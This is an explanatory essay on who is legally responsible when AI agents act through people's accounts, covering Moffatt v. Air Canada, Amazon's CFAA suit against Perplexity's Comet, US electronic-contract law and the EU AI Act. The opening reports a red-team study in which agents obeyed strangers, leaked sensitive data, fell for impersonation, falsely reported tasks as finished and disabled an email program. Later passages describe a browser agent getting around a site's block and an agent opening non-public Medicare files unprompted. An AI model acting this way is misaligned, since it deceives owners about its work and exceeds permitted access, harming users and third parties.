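Twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and fell for someone impersonating an owner. They also passed unsafe practices on to one another. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the computer's state showed that it had not.

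One agent disabled its email program completely in a dispute about keeping a secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, and it did not properly check whether the secret was gone. Disabling the program did not achieve what the request was for.

Some attacks failed. Agents recognised a malicious message sent to several of them at once, refused to help forge an email and resisted some attempts at manipulation. Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures that can happen, so their 11 main cases don't show how often such failures occur. The agents also had unusually broad permissions, and an assistant with access only to a calendar would pose fewer of these dangers.

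The owner and everyone else reached the agents through the same chat and email channels, and a displayed name does not prove who sent a message. Ordinary code can check which account a message came from before the model reads it. The harness could then withhold the command line and the private files whenever someone other than the owner started the run. The model might still follow a stranger's instructions, but the agent could disclose far less.

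## Who has acted when software uses a person's account

When a browser agent places an order through a customer's account, the shop may be unable to tell whether the customer or the agent placed it. The order comes from the same account whether or not the customer chose the items.

Suppose someone asks a browser agent to reorder printer ink, and it buys ten cartridges instead of one. There are five defensible answers to the question of who made that purchase.

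| Candidate | Reason to say they did it | Reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| The user | They asked for ink and let the agent use their login | They never chose ten |
| The company that runs the model | Its model produced the instruction to enter "10" | It knew nothing about the order, and the user started the run |
| The developer of the harness | Its software pressed the button without asking the user | The user may have turned off the confirmation |
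| The shop | It let the agent in and accepted the order | It saw an ordinary order from a customer |
| The software itself | It selected the quantity and made the clicks | It owns nothing, so it cannot pay for a mistake |

One company often fills two of these roles. The question of who acted can also have more than one right answer, because the law treats separately who has to pay for the ink, who has to compensate anyone harmed, and who broke a rule against accessing a computer without permission.

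### A wrong answer, a plugin call and an unwelcome visit

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline came close to blaming the software itself. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page linked from the reply, did not allow applications after the trip.

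British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

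Attribution was fairly easy in that case because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its fares, and the chatbot only made a statement, which Moffatt relied on. Air Canada would have had a much better defence if the same false statement had come from another company's general-purpose assistant.

A plugin call changes something outside the conversation, but the service has agreed in advance to accept such calls. A reservation company that publishes a booking function invites requests from software, and it can require users to connect their accounts first. If the booking is for the wrong night, the user and the assistant's maker may disagree about whose mistake it was, but not about whether the software was allowed to make the request.

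A browser agent needs no such invitation, and the site's owner may have expressly refused it access, as Amazon did when Perplexity's browser, Comet, began shopping there.

### How Comet used Amazon's store

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, according to a federal appeals court opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026). PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegations that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet's agent out of customer accounts, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon says it complained to the chief executive twice in September and sent a formal demand on 31 October. It sued on 4 November.

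Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Chrome. It has an optional agent called the Assistant. The opinion and Perplexity's appeal brief, as reported in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, describe how the Assistant works:

1. The user clicks a tab to switch the Assistant on and asks for something, such as a particular product on Amazon.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as it would for a person.
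3. The Assistant takes a screenshot or a copy of the page's code and sends it from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on what to do next.
5. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, and the cycle continues.

Amazon's servers therefore exchanged messages only with the user's computer, although Perplexity's servers sent the instructions for navigating the store. Perplexity said that users' login details stayed on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

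### The March injunction

Amazon relied most on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, barring Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The hours Amazon's staff had spent on tools to block Comet easily accounted for the $5,000.

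According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the injunction extended the framework of *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) to AI agents for the first time. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered users' contacts from several social networks. With its users' agreement, it caused promotional messages to go out to their Facebook friends, and it continued after Facebook told it by letter to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held the company liable. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a bank deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, and who can't rely on the friend's permission to come back after the bank has thrown him out.

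The comparison seems to fit Comet well, since Amazon had also told Perplexity to stay out, but it assumes that Perplexity had entered the bank. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who writes about such cases, recalls calling the injunction "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. The injunction never took effect. Judge Chesney delayed it for a week, and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold until it could hear Perplexity's appeal (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

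### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion reasons roughly as follows:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, which means a person or an organization.
2. The Assistant is neither. However advanced it is, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes."
3. To access a computer is to enter it, as the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).
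4. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but it never communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and this exchange alone does not amount to entering them.
5. The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

Smith gives two further reasons for caution. The CFAA is primarily a criminal law, so courts read any real ambiguity in it against liability. And if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of helping it, which Congress is unlikely to have wanted. The claim under California law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

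The opinion does not overrule *Power Ventures*. Smith points out that the court in that case assumed Power had accessed Facebook, and that it mostly analyzed whether the access was authorized. If Amazon later proves that Perplexity itself accessed its servers, *Power Ventures* could still help it show that the customers' permission was not enough to authorize that access.

The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" and the facts before them. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), or whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be the one gaining access. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its store through its terms of service.

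### Testing the reasoning

The claim that the Assistant is a tool is sound, but it doesn't establish who used it, because a user and a company can both use the same software. Smith recognizes this and then asks whether Perplexity used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers.

The answer depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. A criminal who takes over a stranger's home computer and uses it to break into a bank never connects to the bank directly either, yet hardly anyone would say that the stranger broke in. The lack of a direct connection therefore cannot clear a company by itself. Comet differs because its users asked for the shopping, so their requests must be part of the reason they count as the ones who entered. The opinion fits this view, as it says only that screenshots and instructions are not access "by themselves".

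Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. The comparison is too generous, because Safari doesn't choose which product to open next. Amazon was right that the Assistant does more than a traditional browser, but that doesn't show that Perplexity was the one using the Assistant.

The fourth premise would no longer hold if the browser ran on the company's servers, because the company's own computer would request the page. This is how a cloud browser such as the one in ChatGPT Work operates. National Law Review lists three facts that could change the result: a direct connection between the provider's and the website's servers, a provider that controls the login, and an agent that gets around technical barriers. A company could reply that its customer is only renting a remote computer and still decides which sites it visits. This argument is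 reasonable when the user names a site and a product, but it relies on the user's request alone, whereas the Ninth Circuit could also rely on where the connection came from.

It would be odd if responsibility depended entirely on where the software runs. A shopper who asks for the same kettle through Comet and through a cloud browser has made the same decision, and Amazon receives the same order. The law may still need to distinguish the two cases, since the CFAA concerns entry to computers, but developers could then avoid liability by moving part of their software onto the user's laptop.

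**If the user gave only a broad goal**, it may be unclear whether they intended to access a particular site. Suppose someone tells an agent on their own computer to keep the house supplied for under $200 a month, and it chooses Amazon without the user ever seeing the site. The connection still comes from the user's computer, but the CFAA requires intentional access, and the user didn't specifically intend to access Amazon. One could say that they intended the agent to enter whatever shops it needed, like someone who sends a friend out for groceries. This argument works for shops in general, but not for a shop that has told the agent to stay out, unless the user knew about the refusal.

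If the user did not intend to access the store and software cannot legally have intentions, perhaps nobody accessed it intentionally. Alternatively, a court could attribute the choice to the company whose servers generated it, as Amazon argued. The court did not decide which view is right because, in this case, a user had sent the Assistant to Amazon.

### After the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

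Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If the disputed claim is about how those servers connect to Amazon, the accusation directly challenges the fourth premise. The amended complaint also relies more on contract law.

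At a hearing on 20 November on Perplexity's request to dismiss the new complaint, Judge Chesney indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That claim avoids the question of who acts when an agent uses a person's account, because an employee is plainly a person. By 1 December the court had dismissed some of Amazon's claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads continue, though Amazon still has to prove them (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

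Under contract law, the customer may be the one at fault. Amazon's customers agree to its terms when they use the store, so if they are the ones entering it when an agent acts for them, they are the obvious people to have broken those terms. Amazon is unlikely to want to sue shoppers, but it could close their accounts or argue that Perplexity wrongly encouraged them to break their agreements.

### An agent that no user sent

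In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No user's request led to this, so the Ninth Circuit's answer, that the user did it, can't apply here. In the gym case, Andrew Bird had at least asked about moving up the waiting list.

If the agent is a tool and no customer was using it, the natural answer is that OpenAI was, since it was running the agent. The portal's operator might share some blame if it protected the files badly, but poor protection wouldn't have given anyone else permission to read them. Blaming the agent alone would leave nobody responsible for notifying the people affected or preventing a repeat.

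Whether OpenAI committed an offence is a separate question. The US ruling has no force in Australia, whose Criminal Code covers a person who "causes" unauthorised access to restricted data, so it matters less whose computer connected to the portal. But the person must also intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and a company could truthfully say that none of its staff did either. A civil claim for carelessness would depend on whether the company should have foreseen and prevented what its agent did. Each incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face a month later, makes that easier to show.

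### Whether an agent must identify itself

A browser sends a user-agent string with each request, a short piece of text that normally names the browser and its version. Amazon wanted Comet to use this string to show when its agent was active, complaining that it couldn't otherwise tell the agent from a human customer. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

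Amazon's main argument is security. In its October 2025 letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) wrote that disguising the agent interfered with its efforts to manage risk, and cited reports that attackers could use prompt injection to make Comet steal data. Knowing that an agent is active could help a shop look for signs of such an attack. But there was little evidence about Amazon's own store. The appeals court noted that only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon.

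Amazon also argues that businesses should be able to choose whether to take part. It made this argument about Meta's Muse, which it blocked in September after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin quotes a spokesperson who compared such agents to food delivery apps and said the apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to be listed. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords.

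Perplexity argued in a blog post called "Bullying is not innovation" that an agent acting for a user has that user's permissions, as Search Engine Journal reports. On that view, a customer who may browse the store may also send software to do it. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising income, saying that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Amazon has its own shopping agents, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether to allow a competitor's.

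Both companies treat identifying an agent and admitting it as almost the same question, since the string would let Amazon block the agent. A rule could separate the two by requiring agents to identify themselves while preventing large shops from turning them away merely because they ignore advertisements or belong to a competitor. Without such protection, a developer has good reason not to identify its agent. Identification would still help customers, because when an order is wrong, a record that an agent placed it would help establish what happened.

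A user-agent string is a weak basis for such a rule because any program can send a false one. The cryptographic signatures that OpenAI uses for its cloud browser are much harder to fake. A site can sometimes detect an agent that doesn't identify itself, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse.

### What existing law says about automated contracts

US law dealt with contracts made by software long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted in some form, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can initiate an action or respond without a person reviewing it. Under the act, such a program can form a contract with a person. Two programs can also form one, even if nobody knew what they had done or read the terms.

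The Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. According to its official comments, this includes what the person's electronic agent does, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." The E-SIGN Act does not specify how to decide whether an action is attributable.

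The person who ordered ten ink cartridges would therefore probably be bound by the purchase, subject to the shop's returns policy. The 1999 Act does let someone cancel after making a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct it. This would help a shopper who accidentally typed "10" into a badly designed automated checkout, but it doesn't clearly help one whose own agent typed it.

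The drafters assumed that electronic agents would follow preset programs. But in their comments they anticipated that artificial intelligence might one day allow such agents "to act autonomously, and not just automatically," and they invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly. A court might reasonably treat an order for ten cartridges as the user's act but hesitate to do the same when an agent buys a car.

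### Agents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and produces outputs, including decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. That definition covers a browser agent. An annex on general-purpose models includes a model's autonomy and the tools it can use in its criteria for deciding whether the model poses a systemic risk.

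The Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Perplexity would be Comet's provider, and a company whose staff used Comet to order supplies would be a deployer, but a person using it to buy ink for their home would be neither.

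Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk uses, which don't include ordinary shopping. A company that used an agent to screen job applications, for instance, would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the agent. The Act leaves it mainly to other laws to determine whether an agent's purchase binds its user and who pays for the damage if it goes wrong.

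Article 50 of the EU AI Act comes closest to addressing the dispute over whether agents must identify themselves. If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule would probably cover an agent that emails a restaurant's manager to ask for a table. An agent that fills in the restaurant's booking form exchanges data with a server, so the rule probably doesn't require it to identify itself, even if the manager later reads the reservation.
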